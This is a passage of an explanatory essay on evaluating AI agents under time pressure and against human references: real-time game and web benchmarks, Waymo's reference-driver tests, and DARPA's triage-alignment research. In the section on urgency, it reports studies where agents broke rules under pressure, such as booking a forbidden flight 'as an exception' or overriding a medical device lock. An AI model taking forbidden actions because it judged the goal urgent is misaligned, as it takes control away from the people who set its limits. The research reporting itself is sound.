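In the three games by Wen and colleagues, an agent has to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards apples that soon disappear, or cook soup with a partner who acts independently. The researchers used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to compare three agent designs. One, a quick agent, gives a short answer at every step. Another, a planning agent, reasons for as long as it needs, then carries out a plan of several moves.

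The third design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The planning model reasons continuously. Near the end of each step, the quick model reads the latest state and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses a move.

The table gives the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result in any run.

| Tokens per step | Quick agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
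|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent came first with 32,000 tokens per step and last with 8,000. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that eating the nearest apple would trap the snake, but by then the snake had moved on. The quick agent always answered in time, but it went for the nearest apple and got trapped. With 8,000 tokens per step, the quick agent's average score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

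AgileThinker has an obvious advantage because it runs two models. But when Wen and colleagues made the two models share a single output limit, the average fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the design.

These time limits are long for an emergency. On DeepSeek's own service, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes, and the researchers used six-minute steps when they repeated the test in real time. The planning agent averaged 0.05 with that much time for each move. That is a serious weakness, but the results are better evidence about agents that never check whether the world has changed than about agents that, like a pilot in an emergency, have only seconds to act.

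### Practice under the clock

Schneider and colleagues tested much shorter limits, from 400 tokens per step down to 50. They started every agent from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The agents then learned by trial and error in Frogger and Snake under different conditions.

One agent was trained without a time limit. Another was trained with a fixed limit, and the program forced it to answer when it reached that limit. The researchers' own agent began with 1,600 tokens per step, and they lowered this limit at regular intervals until it matched the one used in the test. They also inserted each new state into this agent's reasoning as soon as it arose. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the limit fell from 400 tokens to 50.

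| Agent | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without a clock | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| AgileThinker, built from that agent | 60% | 52% |
| Learned with forced answers | 43% | 54% |
| Learned under a tightening clock | 18% | 31% |

The reactive agent's scores did not fall as the time limit got shorter, but they were low throughout. The two agents that had learned to reason under a time limit matched or beat it even at 50 tokens. So very little time was not a good reason to skip reasoning altogether, at least for an agent that had learned to reason briefly.

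Schneider and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "always useful", which goes too far. They did not test a time limit too short for any reasoning. Their reactive agent was also a small language model that had to learn the game from scratch, so the result may not apply to a stored table like the one in ACAS X.

In a further test on Snake, the researchers added the parts of their method one at a time. At 50 tokens on familiar tasks, the agent that had learned without a clock scored 0.02 out of 1. Practising in real time raised this to 0.55, adding the new states raised it to 0.60, and tightening the clock gradually raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar task, the same changes raised the score from 0.01 to 0.52, then 0.57, then 0.60. Practising in real time produced most of the gain in both cases, but gradual tightening helped much less on the unfamiliar task.

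Agents may not need special training to respond to new information while they reason. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gave models a missing detail, a correction or a changed image partway through their reasoning, and found that they could react to it. But an agent that notices a change may still not finish in time.

### When a weaker model does better

Developers can also save time by using a smaller model, or by storing a model's numbers with fewer digits so that the computer handles them faster. Both usually make the model's answers worse. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, measured whether the extra speed was worth it in simulated share trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter. They used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

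| Task | Parameters | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 713 ms | 26.5% gain in a day |
| Trading | 7 billion | 386 ms | 7.3% loss in a day |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 354 ms | rating of 2.33 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 195 ms | rating of 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 142 ms | rating of −1.25 |

The largest model won at trading, where a fast bad decision loses money sooner. In Street Fighter, a mediocre move made in time was usually better than a good move made too late, so a much smaller model won. The smallest model gained nothing from its extra speed, because each move takes about 200 milliseconds to play out and the game can't accept commands faster than that.

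The largest model also gained the most at an intermediate speed. Its slowest version took 1,302 milliseconds and gained 17.2%. Speeding it up to 713 milliseconds raised the gain to 26.5%, but at 623 milliseconds the gain fell to 12.9% because its answers had become too poor.

The trading figures come from the prices of two shares on one day, and the researchers decided how quickly a good price would disappear, so the figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast of profits. A different rule might have favoured a different model. The same agent can be too slow for one job and too hasty for another, so evaluators need a realistic estimate of how fast opportunities disappear in the job the agent will do.

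### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of the models in these studies were small or old by the end of 2026. Two groups tested much newer models in October 2026 and gave their tests almost the same name.

In Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench, the best success rate against a clock in real seconds was 44%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the 12 models, but it completed only 36% of the tasks on all three attempts. In an emergency that happens once, the success rate is the better estimate of an agent's chances. The 36% is the share of tasks on which somebody could have relied on the agent.

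Tang and colleagues also tested the models with less and more reasoning. When the tasks paused while the models reasoned, more reasoning helped all six models they compared. When the clock kept running and allowed 64 tokens per second, more reasoning raised Kimi K3's success rate from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 30%. A developer who used the paused test to choose Opus 5's reasoning setting would have chosen the worse one for this clock.

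More time reduced Opus 5's failures but did not eliminate them. At a low reasoning setting, it completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, and 62% with no time limit.

An AI judge sorted the 2,326 failed runs against the real-time clock by their main cause, and attributed 41% to poor handling of time. Some of its examples would be familiar to an accident investigator:

- In the board game Gomoku, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds to move, kept rechecking the coordinates, and answered after 12.5 seconds.
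- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop the sale of cancelled cruises. It did so, but an update then put one back on sale. The model received the new screen six seconds later, waited, and moved on to other work. This resembles a plan continuation error.
- In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to the right. It chose to wait for one second, and crashed.

People succeeded at the games 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks they succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, probably because they had to read unfamiliar rules while the clock ran. The agents received only one picture per second, so they could miss brief events that a person would have seen.

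*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the other test, RealtimeBench, which scores progress in six types of game from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for it. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model averaged more than 16.62, so responding quickly was not enough to score well either.

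Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol write short instructions for Jev between games, after analyzing Jev's failures and trying other moves in paused copies of the games. The researchers kept new instructions only if they improved Jev's scores on a separate set of games. After two rounds, Jev's average score on a final set of games rose to 24.19, without help from the slower model during play. One round of instructions based on the failures alone had not helped.

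This is another way of deliberating in advance, as the designers of ACAS X did, and an evaluator can read the instructions before anyone uses the agent. But it requires a simulator where the slow model can practise, and the fast model still scored far below the target.

Neither test involves a real emergency. Games suit AI agents unusually well because they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, and many emergencies don't. Both tests used models from October or earlier, and newer ones may already do better.

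### Pressure that exists only in words

A prompt can describe a patient with four minutes to live, but the patient's condition won't change even if the model takes an hour to reply. Tests of this kind measure how a model responds to a description of urgency, so they can't show whether it would act in time.

Even a deadline stated in words can expose a serious fault. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an action was still possible, given the deadline and the time already gone. The models that failed always recommended acting, even when it was too late. A triage agent with this fault might recommend a treatment when it can no longer work.

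Models may also do badly against a real clock because they don't track how much time has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated the terms of a job. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if they could see the time remaining. Evaluators should therefore report whether the agent could see a clock, and should provide one only if the agent will have one when deployed.

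Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied whether urgency makes agents break rules. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the user had stressed the urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception." Without that language, it explained that no permitted route would get the traveller there in time.

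The table shows how often four of the models tested kept the rules and how often they reached the goal. A run could count as reaching the goal even if the agent broke a rule to get there.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
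| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |

Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents trade safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, which broke more rules and reached more goals, better than it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse on both measures. Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations before acting didn't help, and it kept 52.9% of the rules under high pressure. Removing the urgent language before it reached the planning model helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising the share of rules it kept from 46.8% to 55.8%.

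The researchers acknowledge that their pressure came from text and had no material consequences. They infer that agents would behave at least as badly when the stakes are real. This is possible, but a real deadline might have a different effect. An agent with only 50 tokens can't build a long argument for breaking a rule, though it may not have room to recall the rule. The models were also old when the study appeared.

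Some of the violations are also disputable. In one medical case, an agent with no access to outside help overrode a device lock because a patient was dying. The study counts this as a safety failure. Many doctors might have done the same, and UK guidance lets fire commanders depart from procedure in unusual situations. An evaluator who scores only compliance would penalise the exception even if the people who wrote the rule would have approved it.

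### When there is time to ask a person

An agent under pressure can also pass the decision to somebody else. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave models 1,200 workplace dilemmas in which they could follow the company's rule, make an exception, or refer the matter to a superior. In one, an important customer will leave unless the company builds a special feature, which its policy forbids. Other versions of this dilemma add a reason to give in, such as a threat of bad publicity, a private instruction from an executive, or a bonus for the employee.

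Without these additions, OpenAI's GPT-5 referred 31.3% of the cases to a superior. With them, it referred between 54% and 72%, depending on the type of pressure. The two tests offered different choices, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of Jiang and Tang's result. GAIN offers referral as a standard option, whereas in the Tokyo case the agent could only break the rule or refuse. Agents may break fewer rules under pressure when they can easily ask for help.

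Referring a case is often sensible in GAIN. If an executive privately tells an employee to ignore a policy, someone else should probably know. But GAIN sets no time limit, nobody has to answer the request for help, and waiting does no harm. Its figures therefore do not show whether GPT-5 would ask for help when the answer would come too late.

Asking a person helps only if the request, the reply and the action all fit into the time left. Suppose a triage agent needs 2 seconds to write a request, a doctor takes 40 seconds to answer, and the action takes another 10. The total of 52 seconds is fine if the patient can safely wait ten minutes, but too long when a pilot must avoid a midair collision, where TCAS gives pilots five seconds to respond.

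Requests can also pile up. If the agent refers 60% of 40 casualties to the same doctor, and the doctor needs 30 seconds for each, the last of the 24 answers arrives after 12 minutes. A test that presents one patient at a time would not reveal this delay and might reward the agent for its caution.

What an agent does while it waits for help may matter more than whether it asks. Cruise's remote assistants would have connected soon enough if the car had stayed still. Asking for help does little more than create a record unless the agent also holds a safe position, which keeps the person's options open.

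Evaluators could vary how long a person takes to answer the agent's requests, for instance from five seconds to one minute to never. A sensible agent should ask less often as replies get slower, or do something safe while it waits. If it asks just as often when nobody will answer in time, and does nothing else, evaluators should count those requests as missed actions.

### Reporting the results

Agents' rankings can change with the time limit, so a single score is not enough to compare them. It is better to test each agent at several time limits and report the full curve of score against time. Comparing these curves is also a practical substitute for finding the bounded-optimal program.

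The report should also count missed actions and wrong actions separately. Schneider and colleagues did this for Frogger, using an unfamiliar task in which the frog had to cross the road and return. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in each kind of failure, with missed actions first.

| Tokens per step | Learned without a clock | Learned with forced answers | Learned under a tightening clock |
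|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50.8 missed, 0 wrong | 0 missed, 2.8 wrong | 3.4 missed, 2.0 wrong |
| 200 | 92.0 missed, 0 wrong | 0 missed, 72.2 wrong | 5.3 missed, 2.9 wrong |
| 100 | 99.7 missed, 0 wrong | 0 missed, 72.7 wrong | 11.6 missed, 0.1 wrong |
| 50 | 100 missed, 0 wrong | 0 missed, 75.8 wrong | 19.0 missed, 11.7 wrong |

At 50 tokens, the first two agents both fail most of the time, but they need different remedies. The agent that learned without a clock makes no bad moves but never finishes, so faster hardware might help. The agent with forced answers always moves in time, but its moves are usually bad. Its performance collapses between 400 and 200 tokens, so an evaluator who tested only at 400 would have ranked it first, with 97.2% of games won.

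Percentage losses can also mislead. The reactive agent's score did not drop under time pressure because the agent never used the available time. Any figure for an agent's decline should appear next to its actual scores.

Some failures don't fit either category. In one of Pan and colleagues' games of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the position. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already gone down a square when it turned, and it died. Schneider and colleagues' definitions would probably make this a wrong action, though the choice was right for the position the model saw. When an action fails, an evaluator can test it in the position the agent received, and if it works there, the failure was due to delay.

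Evaluators also need to count deliberate waits separately from timeouts. In the driving game, GPT-6 Astra chose to wait before it crashed, but the car did the same thing when time ran out.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each part of the curve. Suppose an agent would have 400 tokens in 98% of its cases and only 50 in the urgent 2%. Based on the Frogger results, the agent with forced answers would succeed about 96% of the time, and the one that learned under a tightening clock about 94%. If 10% of the cases were urgent, the figures would be 90% and 92%. But even when urgent cases are rare, the first agent fails in three-quarters of them, and those may be the ones where someone gets hurt.

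## Comparing AI choices with a human reference

An agent that fails in three-quarters of its urgent cases may still be doing as well as anyone could. An evaluator can check by comparing it with a human reference, which is a model or sample of competent people. Waymo asks whether its cars avoid harm at least as well as an attentive driver could. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asks whether an AI system chooses as trusted people would in cases where experts disagree.

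### An attentive driver in the same conflict

Waymo's long-standing reference is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver that is sober and never looks away from the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, because every driver looks away sometimes.

Their tests cover conflicts that somebody else starts, for example by running a red light. They work roughly as follows:

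1. Engineers build a scenario, usually from sensor data they recorded on a test track.
2. They run the car's software in it and record any collision.
3. They put the reference driver in the same conflict. After a delay for its reaction, it can brake, swerve left or swerve right. They try all three and keep the best result.
4. They estimate how likely each collision was to injure someone seriously.
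5. They add up the results for groups of similar scenarios. The software passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver.

Step 3 gives the reference driver an advantage, because a real person has to pick one manoeuvre without seeing how the others would turn out.

The reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes evident:

reaction time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

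The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to the moment the danger is plain. Suppose the intercept is 0.5 seconds and the slope is 0.6 (both invented). If a child runs out from behind a van and the danger is plain within 0.2 seconds, the driver reacts after 0.62 seconds. If a car drifts slowly out of its lane and the danger takes two seconds to become plain, the driver reacts after 1.7 seconds. A fixed reaction time of one second would be too generous in the first case and too strict in the second.

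Lowering the intercept makes the human reference respond faster. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes the test harder where a collision would do more damage. But Waymo chooses the intercept itself, so it also decides how hard its own test is.

The car's software also needs a realistic delay in simulation. The simulation does not run in real time, so without a delay the software could finish all its calculations before the next sensor reading arrived. Waymo gives each part of the software a running time that it would exceed in only 5% of cases on the road.

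Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and in downtown Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups, and the software passed. The grouping ensures that being very good at avoiding trucks can't make up for hitting cyclists. The software can still do worse than the reference driver in individual scenarios if it does well enough in the rest of the group.

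No library of scenarios is complete. Kusano and colleagues checked theirs against 419 collisions from simulations of what would have happened in road testing if the test driver had not taken over. The library did not cover 106 of these collisions, nearly half of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The team added scenarios to fill the gaps.

Scanlon (2026) reports a smaller comparison, with 16 simulated conflicts. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the reference driver prevented 10. That difference is small, but the software also had the lower risk of serious injury in every conflict. Overall, it removed 93% of that risk, compared with 84% for the reference driver.

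### What the crash record adds

These simulations leave out some of the harm a car can do. The collision count excludes crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind or the car is stationary. The tests also do not estimate whether a sudden stop or swerve would cause a crash with someone outside the original conflict.

Such crashes appear in Waymo's record of 271.3 million driverless miles if they injure anyone. The table compares that record with that of average human drivers. The first two rows follow from the company's published percentages.

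| Crashes | Average human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| With any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 404 | 15 |
| Between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another, with any injury | 169 | 88 |

The last row accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and shows a much smaller improvement than the row above it. In many of these crashes the Waymo car was probably in front, and the simulations exclude collisions of that kind.

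The large reduction in serious crashes seems to have lasted. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and by June 2026 the reduction was 95%. Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to measure its effect on deaths alone.

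However, the average driver is an easier standard than NIEON. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have chosen a standard stricter than the average driver and broader than NIEON. UN News (2026) reports that a new UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. Supporters of the regulation include China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, describes the standard as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules also bar cars from relying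 on software that keeps modifying itself as it drives, which helps evaluators because the policy they test is the one used on the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already defines careless driving by people in almost the same words, as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, which covers far more than how fast they brake.

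NIEON covers much less because it starts when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position the automated car had reached. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman makes this his main criticism of Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash. He argues that a child appearing from among double-parked cars is a normal event at school drop-off, and that a careful driver would already have allowed for it.

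Koopman raises the same objection to a crash six days earlier involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. A driver in a parked car opened a door into the robotaxi's path, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have seen someone sitting in the parked car, slowed down and moved over.

A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter in Santa Monica. Suppose the attentive driver in Waymo's comparison takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, this driver travels 25 feet before braking. Waymo estimates that the driver would hit the girl at 14 mph, which means the driver would have been about 29 feet away when she appeared.

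At 14 mph, the same driver would travel about 20.5 feet while reacting and stop within another 8 feet, just short of her. That speed is slightly below the limit in the school zone the Waymo car had just left.

If Waymo's car braked as hard as the human, it would have needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to slow to 6 mph. So on these assumptions, driving 3 mph slower would have helped more than the machine's faster reaction. The figures depend on the girl appearing at the same distance in each case, and that distance might have been different if the car had arrived later.

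The reference driver's behaviour can also change when the car's does. Kusano and colleagues describe a software update that made the car brake for crossing pedestrians instead of passing close by them. Simulated collisions went up. But because the car now slowed down, the reference driver also started its manoeuvres at a different time, and the comparison barely changed. The new behaviour was more cautious, and Waymo reasonably accepted it, but a comparison of this kind could just as easily hide a change for the worse in how the car approaches pedestrians.

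### A reference driver that can be surprised

Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), is meant to anticipate risks too. Schumann and colleagues built it around surprise. ReD predicts that other drivers will follow the rules, and it keeps to its own plan as long as events fit that prediction. When they stop fitting, surprise builds up, and ReD looks for a new plan only once the surprise passes a threshold. In the recognition-primed decision model, such a prediction is called an expectancy, and ReD acts on it until it fails.

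The model also has human limits. It judges another car's movement by how fast the car's image grows, and cannot detect very slow growth. It considers a limited number of plans, and it needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals. In one simulated run, the car ahead braked suddenly. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 for its surprise to grow enough to change its plan, and 0.2 to move its foot, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

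Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one test, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at one of three angles. At the steepest and shallowest angles, the driver could get around it, and both the people and the model usually did. At the middle angle, it was hard to tell where the car was going. Most of the people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs.

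That is a good result for a model of human behaviour but awkward for a safety benchmark, because an automated car could crash in four out of five of these encounters and still match its reference driver. Waymo calls ReD "careful" and "competent", but the researchers fitted it to how people behaved. Somebody still has to show that those people drove as well as the law expects, and that typical driving wasn't chosen as the standard simply because it was the easiest thing to measure.

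The published version of the model could not settle the Santa Monica case either, because its three tests against human data all begin with a sudden move by another car. Schumann and colleagues note that the model needs more work to represent how people notice movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

### Whether a machine should get a human's allowance

The same research gives some idea of what a machine could do without human limits. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of the middle-angle runs instead of 82%. When they let it change its plan without waiting for surprise to build up, it avoided every collision with a car that turned into its path at an intersection without stopping.

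However, reacting immediately was not always better. When the oncoming car crossed at the shallowest angle, the faster model usually crashed, while the slower one usually escaped. The faster model braked to a halt before the other car's direction was clear, and once it had stopped, it could no longer steer out of the way.

Another version avoided every crash with the oncoming car because it made a single confident prediction of where that car would go and swerved early. Schumann and colleagues warn that this looks right only in hindsight, because the same swerve might have caused a collision if the other driver had turned back into their own lane.

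Some tests make no allowance for human limits. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether driving models react to hazards in their path, counts a collision as unavoidable only if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared could not have prevented it. Even with the shortest warning time of half a second, only 22% to 28% of the cases were unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that braking starts immediately, and even a computer needs some time to recognise a hazard.

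The argument for a human allowance is that it excuses a car for failing to do what no person could. But quick reactions are one of the main reasons for using a machine, so if a car could have stopped and didn't, the developer has a fault to fix even if a person would have done no better.

Comparing reaction times alone also favours the machine, because it tests what machines do best. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's observation that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. A human driver outside a school at 8:30 a.m. understands why the cars have stopped and who might be getting out of them. If the reference driver has a human's slower reactions but not that understanding, the automated car will probably outperform it.

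It seems best to treat the competent human as a minimum and to include how each approaches a danger in the comparison. The UN rules leave room for this. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a January 2026 draft that required automated cars to perform "at least" at the human level and to be free from unreasonable risk. A car could meet the first requirement and fail the second by ignoring a danger it could easily have avoided.

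### When experts disagree

Everyone agrees that the car should not hit the child, but people disagree about some choices medics face in a mass-casualty event, such as whether to stay with one patient or look for others. In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a research programme about such choices.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea for comparing AI decisions with human ones came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with those many radiologists have drawn, and count the program as comparable to a human if its outline falls within their range. DARPA wanted to judge decisions the same way. A drawback is that the test gets easier as the experts disagree more, and if they disagree about everything, almost any choice passes.

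The later work put more emphasis on matching particular people. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes on which medics differ.

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are to blame for the situation get lower priority |
| Affiliation focus | Patients from the medic's own unit get higher priority |
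| Personal safety | The medic's own safety comes first when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | The medic leaves current patients to look for others |

A medic's choices in a set of triage dilemmas provide a score for each attribute, and an AI system can use those scores as its target. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one of the programme's contractors did this, using a language model to rate how strongly each option expresses an attribute and a simple formula to pick the option closest to the target.

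Suppose a medic scores 0.2 out of 1 on affiliation focus. The language model rates treating a soldier from the medic's unit first at 0.9, and treating a stranger first at 0.1. The system picks the option rated closest to the medic's score, so it treats the stranger first. For a medic who scored 0.8, it would treat the soldier first, even though the language model's ratings are the same.

McVay and colleagues tested whether medics trust a system more if it chooses as they do. They recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The participants saw decisions from an AI system that resembled them, one that did not, and a baseline system with no target, and rated how much they trusted each one.

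Systems that chose more like the participant got higher trust ratings, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was .22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and .23 when they matched on several, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

The participants also had to say which system they would hand the decision to. They chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time, the figure Kitware gives as the target for the programme's second phase.

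The weak correlation and the high percentage are compatible. Suppose a sceptical medic rates the aligned system 2.1 out of 5 and the baseline 2.0, while an enthusiastic one rates them 4.6 and 4.5. Most of the variation in trust is between the two medics, so alignment explains very little of it, yet both would choose the aligned system. The 85% does not show how often medics would let an AI system decide, because the medics surveyed had to pick one of the two systems and some might have preferred to decide for themselves.

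### Trust and good choices

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. People can be willing to delegate to a system that chooses badly, especially if it makes the same mistakes they do.

This is a real possibility because the study measured how closely each system's choices resembled the participant's own. A medic who wrongly favours patients from their own unit would probably trust a system that does the same. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so a system with a high target for affiliation focus could earn a medic's trust by breaking the law. Disagreement among medics about an attribute does not make every position on it acceptable.

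DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for companies bidding on related research in 2025, describes the attributes as whatever shapes an expert's decisions apart from competence and expertise. The agency adds that there is no standard set of them and that "we need to understand what to align to." Because the attributes exclude competence, an evaluator would have to establish separately that the system can tell who is bleeding to death, and can do so in time. Neither the trust ratings nor the alignment scores measure how quickly a system decides.

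McVay and colleagues added a study in virtual reality, where people could move around a more realistic emergency and were not limited to a short list of options. Their scores from the dilemmas predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated, and how they reacted when a threat appeared. This answers the objection that people might say one thing in a written exercise and do another when they seem to be in danger, so it makes the scores more believable as a description of the medics. The study does not show that the medics chose well, or that an AI system with the same scores would behave as they did there.

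### Scoring against a panel

Naturalistic researchers often face a similar problem in training, because many of their scenarios have no answer key. One solution is to ask a panel of experts. The New York fire officer Neil Hintze devised a version of this that became known as ShadowBox. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, which may be actions, goals or pieces of information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why.

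The experts' reasons are the most useful part for a trainee because they can show something the trainee missed. An evaluator could give an AI agent the same exercise and ask it to rank the cues, which would help separate a misreading of the situation from a poor response to it. But the ranking is only the agent's own account, so the evaluator should check it with reruns.

A panel's answers are harder to turn into a score when its members disagree. Suppose that six of ten fire officers would evacuate a building at once, three would search it first, and one would wait. If only the majority answer counts, an agent that searches first scores zero, although three experienced officers would do the same. The script concordance test, used in medical education, partly solves this problem. It scores each answer by dividing the number of experts who gave it by the number who gave the most popular answer.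 Evacuating would score 1, searching 0.5 and waiting about 0.17. These scores reflect some of the disagreement, but the officer who would wait may be mistaken, and an agent that made the same mistake would still get some credit.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. Years of service are a poor guide to choosing its members. The chiefs at the pumping station fire had plenty of experience, but not with burning oil tanks, and a panel of them would have produced a confident score for a problem they could not solve. Reputation is little better if colleagues admire people for being decisive. Experts from one department may also agree because they had the same training.

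Evaluators can test the experts before relying on them by including some cases with known answers, such as whether a floor was about to collapse, and dropping anyone who does badly on those. For the replay to be fair, the experts should have only the information and time that the agent had.

A second expert panel also helps. Suppose two independent panels prefer the same option in 70 of 100 scenarios, and an agent agrees with the first panel in 68. The agent agrees with the first panel about as often as the second panel does. Without the second panel, 68% might look like a poor result.

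### Measurable harm and disputed values

Waymo's method requires a harm that people can measure and agree about, such as collisions. Expected utility worked so well for ACAS X for the same reason. The evaluator can then judge the car's choice without asking whether anyone liked it, and may find that most human drivers would have done worse. In the Moment's method can be used for choices where no such measure exists, but the evaluator cannot use it to show that everyone on the panel is wrong.

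Even a measured harm depends on some value judgments. Kusano and colleagues count a collision as a serious-injury event if the chance of a serious injury is at least 10% for an adult pedestrian, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 5% for a collision between vehicles. The threshold for children is lower partly because the injury estimates did not take age into account. Different thresholds could change which software passes. Scoring pedestrians and cyclists separately from vehicles is also a judgment, though probably one most people would support.

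Many emergencies involve both kinds of question. Suppose a triage agent has three patients. One is bleeding heavily from the leg and will die within minutes without a tourniquet. The other two have equally urgent chest injuries, and one of them caused the explosion that hurt everybody. If the agent does not treat the leg first, the evaluator can compare the delay with the time a competent medic would take and estimate the harm. A medic's trust in the agent should not excuse that mistake.

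The order of the two chest patients is different, because treating either first gives the same expected number of survivors. Here it makes sense to ask what trusted medics would do. If they split evenly on whether blame should matter, we learn only that they disagree. Someone with the authority to set the policy then has to decide, preferably before a similar emergency occurs.
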